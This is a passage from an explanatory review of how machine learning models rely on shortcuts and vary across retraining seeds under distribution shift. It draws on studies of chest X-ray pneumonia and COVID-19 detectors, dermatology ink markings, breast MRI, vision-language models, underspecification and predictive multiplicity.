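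For example, suppose a digit's colour matches its label 90% of the time in training, and its shape identifies it correctly 75% of the time in every setting. A model that uses only colour scores 90% in the original setting, and a model that uses only shape scores 75%. If colour still matches 80% of the time in the new setting, the colour model scores 80% and the shape model 75%. The ranking is unchanged, so the benchmark does not reveal that one of the models depends on a shortcut. If colour matches only 10% of the time, the colour model falls to 10% and the shape model still scores 75%. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) describes similar settings with coloured digits, in which standard methods did well where colour matched the label 90% or 80% of the time and poorly where the relationship was reversed.

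Salaudeen and colleagues found that in most leading benchmarks, models that score higher on the original test also tend to score higher after the shift, so they consider most of these benchmarks unsuitable for testing whether a model avoids shortcuts. They recommend looking for data from events that break an old association, such as a pandemic. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that detected collapsed lungs partly from the chest tubes doctors insert to treat them. If every hospital in a benchmark supplied images of treated patients, such a model could rank first at all of them and still miss undiagnosed patients.

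Despite this argument, benchmarks with clean lines can still be useful. If a hospital's patients differ from the training data in the same way the benchmark's patients do, the line is good evidence about which model the hospital should choose. A stronger objection is that a cue that keeps helping on average in new settings is not a shortcut.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the average can hide large groups of cases for which the cue does harm. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which models were right about each case in the new setting. They then used an optimisation procedure to search for a subset of cases on which models with higher held-out accuracy did worse. To guard against a chance result, they chose the subset using some of the models and checked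 it on others.

On photographs from a new camera trap, the correlation between held-out and new accuracy was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 images, about 16% of the total. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, it was 0.86 overall and −0.60 on 55,000 of the 71,433 images. A small example shows how most cases can go against the overall trend:

| Cases answered correctly | Better model on the held-out test | Worse model on the held-out test |
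|---|---|---|
| 77 cases in the subset | 55 | 58 |
| 23 other cases | 21 | 13 |
| All 100 cases | 76 | 71 |

Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so difficulty alone does not explain the negative correlation found in some subsets. The negative correlation was weaker but still present when the models used for checking came from different families of network. The subsets varied greatly in size, and on a benchmark of photographs, paintings and sketches, the largest one with a clearly negative correlation had only 250 of the 3,929 images.

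A subset found by a search may not match the patients that any clinic will see. In the X-ray data, 68% of the selected images showed certain conditions of the lung lining, compared with 61% of all images. For most of the other datasets, nobody yet knows what the selected cases have in common. The researchers wrote in the preprint that the overall correlation is "often" an artefact of pooling unlike cases, but changed this to "can be" in the published version.

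### Choosing a model and certifying one

A developer choosing between models only needs to know how they rank after the shift. If similar models' accuracies before and after a similar shift have fallen close to a line, choosing by held-out accuracy is reasonable and requires no further testing. Miller and colleagues found that such lines tend to recur across related shifts. Their CIFAR-10 models followed a line on each of four other collections of photographs.

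Without such evidence, the developer should label some cases from the new setting and compare the candidates on them, including versions saved earlier in training that have lower held-out scores. If two models would score 86% and 80% in the new setting, 400 labelled cases are just enough to separate them, because the margin of error on the difference is about five points. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a training method meant for new domains is incomplete until it includes a rule for choosing among models.

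Someone who must certify a model needs to know its accuracy in the new setting, not just that it is the best of the candidates. The certifier can use the line to estimate that accuracy only if they know its slope and offset. With labelled cases from the new setting, they can test the model directly. A score of 86% on 400 cases has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, and the cases can also show whether the model does much worse on any known group of patients.

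The line is more useful later, when the developer updates the model. If earlier versions fell close to the line, the developer can use the new version's held-out score to predict its accuracy in that setting without labelling more data. This works only while the setting and the training method stay the same. On iWildCam, pretraining alone put models on a different line.

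## Experiments that show which cues a model relies on

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found groups of cases on which models with better test scores did worse, but they usually could not identify the cue responsible. Finding that cue requires an experiment in which researchers change one cue, in the images or in the training data, and measure how the model's answers change.

### Why a held-out test rewards a shortcut

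Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. A random split puts the same cues in the training and test data. If 90% of the training X-rays with a printed arrow show disease, about 90% of the test X-rays with an arrow will too, so a model that uses the arrows gains accuracy on both. Standard training favours any cue that lowers the error, whether or not it has anything to do with the disease.

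### Pneumonia and the hospital behind the image

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York and a network in Indiana. They trained networks on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both, and kept the Indiana images for external testing. The table gives the AUROC of each network.

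| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on X-rays from both hospital systems scored 0.931 on the pooled data, but within either system it did about as well as the network trained there alone. Its high pooled score came from comparing patients across the two systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so the hospital was a good clue to the diagnosis.

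Zech and colleagues measured how well hospital system alone predicts pneumonia by scoring a rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. Its AUROC was 0.861. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the patients without pneumonia came from NIH. For a random pair of one patient with pneumonia and one without, the rule therefore ranks them correctly about 0.92 × 0.80 ≈ 74% of the time. In another 25% of pairs, both patients come from the same system, and these ties count as half, which brings the total to about 0.86.

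The pooled network scored 0.815 in Indiana, higher than its score within either training system, so the shortcut had inflated the pooled test score and the network was not unusually bad in Indiana. The pooled test would still have misled a buyer, because with the alarm threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the network cleared 71% of patients without pneumonia in that test but only 23% in Indiana.

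Zech and colleagues then trained a separate network to identify the hospital system from the X-ray. It did so correctly for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One strong clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

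Using data from a single hospital does not remove such cues either. Within Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors on 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had an inverted colour scheme. The researchers noticed this only by looking through the images by hand.

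A network that can recognise the hospital might not use that ability to predict pneumonia. To test whether it does, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospital systems, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the systems.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Rate at Mount Sinai | AUROC, pooled test | AUROC, Indiana |
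|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

With equal pneumonia rates, the held-out score accurately predicted the Indiana score. As the hospital became more informative about pneumonia, the held-out score rose and the Indiana score fell. The evidence for the fall is weaker because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. The 95% confidence intervals there overlap, at 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced network and 0.552 to 0.730 for the one in the last row. In the original data, pneumonia was about 28 times as common at Mount Sinai as at NIH, which lies between the 9-to-1 and 99-to-1 ratios in the experiment.

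Zech and colleagues could not fully explain the difference in pneumonia rates. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, and many were too unstable to leave the ward for an X-ray. The software that labelled its images also counted a case as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

### Tracing the cues in COVID-19 models

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups trained networks on X-rays of people with COVID-19 from one source and X-rays of people without it from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this near worst-case confounding, because any systematic difference between the sources predicts the label perfectly. A rule based on the source therefore fits the data as well as one based on the lungs.

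DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this design with 408 positive images, mostly cropped from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. They built a second dataset in which both the positive and negative images came from the region of Valencia in Spain. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. The networks had AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on held-out images from the dataset they were trained on, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing in one case and 60% in the other.

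Simpler networks showed the same drop. So did networks tested only against positive cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so a difference in what the label meant is unlikely to explain it. The researchers then looked for the cues in three steps.

1. They computed saliency maps, which give each pixel a share of the credit for the network's output. For pixel $i$ of image $x$, the share is
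$$\phi_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x',\alpha}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$
where $f$ is the network's output, $x'$ is a random COVID-negative training image and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The formula blends $x'$ into $x$ and records how strongly the output responds to each pixel along the way. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows, image corners and the diaphragm.
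2. They trained a generative network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and the reverse. It changed the density of the lungs, which is a real sign of disease, but it also added and removed markers and altered the image borders. The COVID-19 networks reliably classified the altered images as the opposite class.
3. They edited images by hand. In one example, they swapped the left-right markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative image's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The positive image's fell only slightly, to about 99%.

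The third step gives the most direct evidence because it changed only the marker. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps changed the network's output for the positive image as much as swapping the marker did, and only four did for the negative image. The positive image's score shows that the network also used other cues.

Some shortcuts also work at new hospitals. The networks used the patient's position in the picture, which differed between positive and negative cases in both datasets. They could also recognise a patient's sex in both, so if men and women had COVID-19 at different rates, sex could raise the score on both datasets. Testing on another hospital's data can therefore miss a shortcut, as in the earlier example where both hospitals use portable scanners for their sickest patients. Zech and colleagues raise the same concern.

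There is little sign that these networks harmed patients. The University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) reported that hospitals had installed at least one of them, COVID-Net, but that nobody knew whether doctors used it for diagnosis or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests.

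Data quality seems to matter more than network design. Janizek told Physics World that changing the network's architecture had a limited effect, while collecting better data had a very sizable one. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* supports this. It describes networks trained to detect specific cues, such as image sharpness and contrast, and tests whether each cue separates positive from negative cases. Sharpness and contrast both did in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither did in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain cues that the paper didn't test.

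### Ink on the skin

Doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the ink affects a melanoma detector that was already certified as a medical device in Europe. The study used three sets of close-up images of 130 lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas). On marked skin, the detector gave higher melanoma scores and wrongly flagged significantly more of the harmless moles.

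The ink carries some information in an ordinary collection of clinical images, because doctors mark the lesions that worry them. A network that uses it is partly repeating the doctor's suspicion. The certified detector shows that a finished product can still rely on such a cue. A later study, *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, kept images with surgical markings because every lesion in its data needed removal anyway, but it acknowledged a theoretical risk that doctors had marked the thicker melanomas more often.

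### Building the shortcut in

In the X-ray studies, researchers had to work out which cues the networks used, whereas Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) chose the cues in *SpurBreast*. Using MRI scans of more than 900 breast cancer patients, they trained networks to detect whether a single slice of a scan contained tumour. In each experiment, all the training slices with tumour came from patients with one property, and all those without came from patients with another. For example, the tumour slices might all come from scanners with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla and the rest from 3-tesla scanners.

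The validation set had the same built-in link, so it served as an ordinary held-out test. The final test set came from randomly chosen patients and had no such link. Won and colleagues trained two types of network, and the table gives both accuracies where they differ.

| Cue linked to the label | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (small random sample) | 71% and 75% | 77% and 79% |
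| Type of surgery | 70% and 75% | 74% and 77% |
| Ethnicity | 85% and 81% | 72% and 71% |
| Menopause status | 85% and 71% | 71% and 69% |
| Scanner field strength | 99% | 52% and 55% |
| Image upright or upside down | 100% | 52% |

The networks trained with the last two cues learned almost nothing about tumours. Won and colleagues repeated those two experiments ten times with different patients. Each time, validation accuracy reached about 100% while test accuracy stayed at about 50%.

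Every cue in the table predicted the label perfectly in training, but the harm ranged from 2 points to more than 20, depending on how easily a network can read the cue from the image. A slice contains little trace of which operation the patient will have. Menopause changes the density of breast tissue, so a network can detect it to some extent, and the networks trained with that cue or with ethnicity lost 5 to 10 points. Field strength affects the whole image, although people cannot see the difference between the two kinds of scan. A developer therefore cannot tell which cues in a dataset are dangerous just from how closely they match the label.

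### What these experiments leave uncertain

Ordinary clinical data rarely contain a link between a cue and the label that holds for every training case, so SpurBreast shows the effect of a shortcut at its strongest. It does not estimate how much performance drops when the link holds for 60% or 70% of cases. But perfect links do occur by accident, as in the COVID-19 datasets, and Zech and colleagues found a clear effect at a ratio of 9 to 1.

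Saliency maps are weaker evidence than edited images because they show only where the network's output is sensitive. A highlighted lung could mean that the network has detected disease or just one scanner's contrast. Maps also help little with a cue such as field strength, which affects every pixel. Zech and colleagues call the available methods inexact. Looking at a few maps can also be falsely reassuring. Janizek told the Allen School that a system may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that problems become clear only over many images.

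Editing an image tests only the cues that someone has thought of, and the relevant patient groups may not be known until a system is in use. Gourabathina and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, where the groups that mattered changed with new variants, vaccination and treatment.

### Shortcuts in large vision-language models

Large vision-language models answer questions about images and learn from web-scale data without a fixed set of labels, so nobody can list every misleading correlation in that data. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore started from a model's mistakes. From about 56,000 multiple-choice questions, they collected 11,225 that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out 194 errors that seemed to come from a misleading cue, such as an umbrella that leads the model to say it is raining on a sunny day.

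The researchers tested each suspected cue by generating ten images with it and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept a question if the accuracy of at least one of three models was 30 or more percentage points lower when the cue was present. This left 124 cues.

They then tested 15 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Model | Ordinary questions | Generated images with the cue |
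|---|---|---|
| o3 | 85.5% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 47.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.8% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 73.1% | 42.6% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models scored at least 30 points lower on the images with the cue, including the 12 that had not helped to select the questions. The ordinary questions differ from the selected ones in other ways too, so the cue may not explain the whole gap. The benchmark also doesn't measure how common such errors are. The 124 cues came from about 0.2% of the original questions, but the search covered only GPT-4o's mistakes and relied on GPT-4o to suggest which ones to keep. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

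Warning a model about misleading features helped somewhat. GPT-4o's accuracy on the generated images rose from 42.9% to 58.1%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about two points. Fine-tuning had a larger effect. After training on generated images for some of the cues, a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, improved from 35.2% to 78.4% on questions with cues absent from that training, but its performance on ordinary questions dropped by 14%. Yang and colleagues take this drop as a sign that shortcuts contribute to the models' usual scores, although fine-tuning on a small set of artificial images might itself have caused some of the loss.

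## Retraining the same model: underspecification

The experiments on markers, ink and scanners examined networks that were already trained. Training the same network again produces a different one, because training starts from random internal numbers and takes the examples in random order. A number called the seed determines both. Changing the seed usually moves held-out accuracy by a fraction of a point, so developers tend to treat the resulting networks as interchangeable. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues challenged this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020; journal version 2022). They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally good test scores, and they showed that such models can behave very differently on other data.

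### Forced shortcuts and arbitrary choices

Sometimes a shortcut is the best rule that the training data offer. In SpurBreast, for example, every repeat of the field-strength experiment performed at chance. D'Amour and colleagues call such failures structural. The training data conflict with the conditions of use, so a model that does as well as possible on the training data must do badly in use.

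In an underspecified problem, a rule that works in both the original setting and deployment scores the same on the held-out test as a rule that works only in the original setting. Standard training does not favour the better rule, so the one a developer gets depends on the random seed or some other arbitrary detail.

Retraining helps to tell these failures apart. Suppose a developer trains the same model ten times, and the ten networks each score 95% on the held-out test but average 80% at a new hospital. If they all score between 79% and 81% at that hospital, the developer probably needs different training data. If they range from 65% to 94%, the training procedure can already produce a good network, and the developer needs a way to identify it. Both problems can occur together, as on Camelyon17, where average accuracy fell sharply at the fifth hospital and also varied widely across the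 ten runs.

### An epidemic judged from its first weeks

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with a textbook model of an epidemic that has only two unknown numbers. An infected person passes the disease to $\beta$ people a day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. If $s$ is the share of the population still susceptible and $i$ the share currently infected, then

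$$\frac{di}{dt}=\beta s i-\frac{i}{D}$$

In the first weeks, $s$ is close to 1, so infections grow exponentially at a rate of $\beta-1/D$. We can estimate this rate from case counts in those weeks, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. For example, $\beta=0.3$ with $D=10$ and $\beta=0.7$ with $D=2$ both give a rate of 0.2 a day, so infections double about every three and a half days in either case.

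The two epidemics later diverge. Infections peak when $s$ has fallen to $1/(\beta D)$, and the share of people infected at that moment is

$$i_{\text{peak}}=1-\frac{1+\ln(\beta D)}{\beta D}$$

| $\beta$ | $D$ | Early growth | Infected at the peak | Ever infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 per day | 10 days | 0.2 per day | 30% | 94% |
| 0.7 per day | 2 days | 0.2 per day | 4.5% | 51% |

A forecaster who held back some of the early days as a test would find that both versions predict them equally well. More case counts would at first do little to distinguish the versions, because even when one person in 1,000 is infected, the two growth rates differ by only about 1%. A fitting program that starts from a different guess for $D$ can therefore stop at a different pair of values with the same test error. A study of how long patients stay infectious would settle which version is right, but that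 is a different kind of evidence from case counts.

### The retraining protocol

A neural network has millions of parameters, so nobody can list all the rules that fit its training data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues instead sample some of these rules.

1. They train the same model many times, changing only the seed or another detail that developers consider arbitrary.
2. They confirm that the held-out scores are nearly equal.
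3. They run every model on stress tests, which probe a required behaviour that the ordinary test does not measure.
4. They compare the spread of scores on the two kinds of test and check whether a better held-out score goes with a better stress score.

Some of their stress tests score each subgroup separately, some use data from a shifted setting, and some change one feature of an input to see whether the model's prediction changes.

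A wide spread on a stress test is weak evidence if the test is small. Sampling error alone can have a standard deviation of up to 0.2 percentage points on a test of 50,000 images and 3 points on a test of 287, the sizes of two stress tests described below.

### What the retrained models did

The clearest result for images comes from 50 copies of the ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet. Their held-out accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On pixelated versions of the test images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about 22 times as large. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 networks would be about 11 points apart on the pixelated images, even though their ImageNet scores were nearly the same. The size of the effect depends on the stress test. The standard deviation was only about 0.2 points on ObjectNet, which contains photos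 of household objects that are overturned or oddly placed.

The medical imaging results are weaker evidence of underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic damage in photographs of the retina and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from training. The networks' AUROCs varied more on these images than on the ordinary test. But ten networks give only a rough estimate of the spread, and there were only 287 images from the new camera, so a handful of them can change a network's rank. The researchers also retrained a classifier of skin conditions and found that networks with similar overall accuracy differed in how well they did on patients with particular skin types. Chance would produce some variation in any small group of patients, so these differences point to underspecification only where they are larger than chance would explain.

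Underspecification also occurs outside neural networks, for example in genetic risk scores, which add up the effects of many variants in a person's DNA. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so almost any variant in a cluster can stand in for the one that affects the trait. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 risk scores for pressure inside the eye by choosing different representatives from the clusters. The scores performed about equally well in the British population used to build them. In a different population the clusters differ, so a stand-in may no longer accompany the variant that affects the trait. The rank correlation between the scores' performance in the two populations was 0.135, so choosing the best score in the first population would have been only slightly better than choosing at random for the second.

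In the kidney example, the retrained versions differed little in average score. The model uses hospital records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict which patients will develop acute kidney injury. It can use a patient's blood results, but also the time of day when staff ordered the tests, which reflects how the hospital works. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions, then changed the recorded times and the mix of laboratory tests. The spread between the versions was 1.1 to 1.2 points before the changes, depending on the time of day, and 1.6 to 2.0 points afterwards. The differences in decisions about individual patients are more worrying than this spread, which a buyer comparing averages might reasonably ignore. When the data changed, two versions that differed only in seed reversed their decisions for partly different sets of patients.

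The largest differences between retrained copies appeared on language tasks. In 2019, R. Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. The researchers then tested them on pairs in which the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first. For example, "the lawyer visited the doctor" does not follow from "the doctor visited the lawyer". Accuracy on these cases ranged from 0% to 66%. A copy that mostly checks whether the two sentences share the same words gets these cases wrong, and the ordinary test contains too few of them to reveal this flaw. D'Amour and colleagues also retrained BERT and found that copies differed in how strongly they associated occupations with gender.

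*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) reports significant variation on other tests too. BERT models also pretrained from different seeds varied in how they handled antonyms and numbers, and 100 small image networks varied in their performance on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

### How often the spread is large

These examples come from tests chosen to reveal differences between retrained models, so they do not show how much those models differ under a typical shift. WILDS is better evidence, because Koh and colleagues chose its shifts for the size of the average drop, not for the spread between runs. They found an average standard deviation of 2.0% on held-out data and 2.6% after the shift, which they consider comparable. They left out Amazon and CivilComments, where the score after the shift covers a smaller group and varies more for that reason alone. They suggest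 that training on several domains and choosing models on a separate validation domain may have kept the spread small.

Results vary even less on tabular data. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) repeated some of its experiments with different seeds, running 45 trials with five types of model on three datasets and measuring accuracy before and after the shift. The confidence intervals overlapped in all but four cases.

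The choice of network also matters. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) took networks pretrained on large image collections and fine-tuned each one three times on PACS, a benchmark whose test pictures differ in style from the training pictures, such as sketches instead of photographs.

| Network | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy on the new style |
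|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.46 ± 0.19 | 82.83 ± 1.32 |
| ResNet-152 | 96.49 ± 0.64 | 89.20 ± 0.52 |
| ConvNeXt-small | 97.69 ± 0.09 | 92.60 ± 0.15 |

The spread on the new style was about nine times as large for ResNet-50 as for ConvNeXt-small, though three runs are too few to measure it well. In the table, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 have the same held-out accuracy, but ResNet-152 is six points better on the new style, a larger difference than the spread across seeds.

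An average spread can hide runs that fall into two groups. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) fine-tuned networks to judge whether two objects in a picture are the same. The runs all started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the order of the examples. For the two best configurations, most of the five runs did well on all three new test sets, but one or two did substantially worse on all three, so a developer who trains once could get either kind of network.

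The variation can be extreme for a property that standard training does not reward. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures the share of inputs for which a network's answer provably stays the same under small changes to the input. Across ten seeds, this share had a standard deviation of 28.8% and a range of 83 points. By comparison, the paper cites a standard deviation of 0.1% for the ImageNet accuracy of 50 ResNet-50 networks. Robustness to every small change is a much stricter requirement than accuracy on images from a new camera, so these figures are weak evidence of how much performance varies under ordinary shifts.

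### Why the line across models survives

Miller and colleagues found that held-out accuracy predicts accuracy after many shifts almost perfectly. This is compatible with the divergence among retrained models, because they compared models ranging from poor to excellent, while retrained models have almost the same held-out score.

For any line, $R^2$ equals one minus the variance around the line divided by the total variance. Suppose that accuracies after a shift have a standard deviation of 15 points across many kinds of model, and that each model lands 2.4 points from the line on average because of its seed, measured again as a standard deviation. Then

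$$R^2 = 1-\frac{2.4^2}{15^2}\approx 0.97$$

Now keep only 50 copies of one network, whose held-out accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.11 points. If the line has a slope of 1.1, it can explain a standard deviation of only about 0.12 points in their new accuracies:

$$R^2=\frac{0.12^2}{0.12^2+2.4^2}\approx 0.003$$

The scatter around the line is the same in both calculations. It hardly matters when choosing between a network that scores 60% on the held-out test and one that scores 90%, but it accounts for nearly all the difference in shifted accuracy between two copies that both score 76%. Similarly, D'Amour and colleagues had selected the genetic scores for nearly equal performance in the first population, so it is unsurprising that this performance had a low correlation with performance in the second.

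Each point on the plots by Miller and colleagues is a single model, not an average over seeds, so their $R^2$ values already include this scatter. The scatter must be small on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where $R^2$ is above 0.99, but it is larger for pixelated images. On Camelyon17 it persisted in averages over ten runs, so the seed cannot be its only cause.

A tiny lead on the held-out test is a poor reason to prefer one copy of a network over another trained with a different random seed. A 2023 study by Keller Jordan, cited in *On the Extreme Variance*, found that seeds that did better on one set of test data did no better on average on a second set (the correlation was 3.1%). The developer can instead choose between the copies with a stress test, if one exists for the behaviour that matters.

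### Conflicting decisions about the same person

Even without dataset shift, retrained models can also have the same accuracy but misclassify different cases. If two models each misclassify 10% of cases on a yes-or-no question, they can disagree on up to 20% of cases, because they disagree only where exactly one of them is wrong. Their test scores do not show whether the actual figure is 1% or 20%.

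Marx, Du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, study this problem in lending and in predicting whether offenders will reoffend. They start with the set of competing models, those whose error is within a small margin $\epsilon$ of the best model's. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) formally defines a problem as having predictive multiplicity if at least one competing model disagrees with the best model about at least one case. Nearly every realistic problem meets this condition, so measures of the extent of multiplicity are more useful, and Marx and colleagues propose two.

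- Ambiguity is the share of people whose decision would change under at least one competing model.
- Discrepancy is the largest share whose decision would change if the developer switched to a single competing model.

For example, suppose a bank's best model has three competitors, and switching to them would change the decisions for 30, 40 and 50 of 1,000 applicants, respectively. If no applicant appears in more than one of these groups, ambiguity is 12% and discrepancy is 5%. The bank could switch models with little effect on its profits, but the decisions for 12% of applicants depend on which model it uses.

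Marx and colleagues found that competing models for the same real dataset can make highly conflicting predictions. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends the analysis to models that estimate a risk instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. It measures the range of risks that competing models assign to each person, and finds that these risks can differ substantially and that the differences can disproportionately burden marginalised people.

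Researchers can also search for competing models deliberately, instead of relying on different random seeds to produce them. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) trains sets of models to have similar held-out performance but behave differently outside the training distribution. The more such models the method can find, the less the data determine the solution. The paper treats underspecification as a matter of degree, present in all but the simplest tasks, and argues that reducing it requires information about the task. For instance, rotating the training images may help a model recognise flowers but not traffic signs, because the direction of an arrow is part of a sign's meaning.

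### Averaging several runs

If the result of a single training run depends partly on luck, one response is to train several models, called an ensemble, and average their predictions. Averaging reduces errors that differ from run to run, and the random choices in training seem to make the errors differ enough for this to help. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained language models with 300 million parameters and found that loss (the error that training minimises) varied by almost the same amount whether the starting parameter values, the order of the data or both were changed. Changing either one gave most of the benefit of an ensemble.

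Combining networks in an ensemble does not show which rule is right. Suppose seven of ten networks have learned to rely on a scanner's mark and three rely on the tumour. At a hospital whose scanner prints no mark, a majority vote follows the seven. The vote is more stable than a single network, but here it consistently follows the worse rule, while a network picked at random would have a 30% chance of using the better one. A developer who can identify the three better networks with a stress test should use one of them. Otherwise, disagreement among the ten at least shows which cases depend on the arbitrary choice of network.

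### Replications in language models

Results for language models are mixed. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) pretrained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each, for a total of 50 models including the existing runs. Training progressed very similarly across seeds, apart from some outlying runs.

Larger models may also agree more. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained from different seeds give to each next word. The models first became more alike and then diverged. The larger models then slowly converged again, faster the larger they were, but the smaller ones never did. But two models can agree closely about ordinary text and still differ on a rare kind of question, as the 100 copies of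 BERT did.

Grammatical performance seems fairly stable across seeds. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested small language models on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training configurations, with three seeds for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020, and the gap exceeded 0.160 in only a tenth of the conditions. The phenomena with large gaps tended to be ones that the models had learned less well.

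The strongest evidence of divergence comes from an artificial task. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small networks on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The networks never saw the cities' coordinates and differed only in their seeds. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network to give the angle between two lines that connect pairs of cities. Each training question used four cities that were all in the Americas or all outside them, and the new test questions mixed the two groups.

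All 278 networks finished pretraining with losses within a 5% band, but their accuracy on mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 networks scored 30% or more, and just two of those were among the 27 with the lowest pretraining loss. Held-out accuracy on the familiar kind of question predicted accuracy on mixed questions better, with a correlation of 0.51. It was still not enough to identify the networks that did well on mixed questions, because the median network scored 89% on the familiar kind and many high scorers failed on the mixed ones. Changing the fine-tuning seed had a much smaller effect than changing the pretraining seed.

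Yang and Park trace the difference to how each network represents the cities internally. They trained two poor networks to reproduce the internal activity of a good one on ordinary pretraining text, and kept this constraint during fine-tuning. The two networks' accuracy on mixed questions rose to 28% and 27%. Training them to copy the good network's outputs instead left them at about 7%, although their answers on the pretraining text came to resemble the good network's more closely. This helps to explain why an ordinary test can miss the difference, since models with similar outputs on familiar text can represent the same facts differently. Copying internal activity also helped in real language models with 160 million and 410 million parameters. In the smaller one, accuracy on questions that require combining two facts rose from 25.6% to 40.3%. The 278-network comparison used tiny networks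 and an invented task, so its sevenfold range is not an estimate for commercial models.

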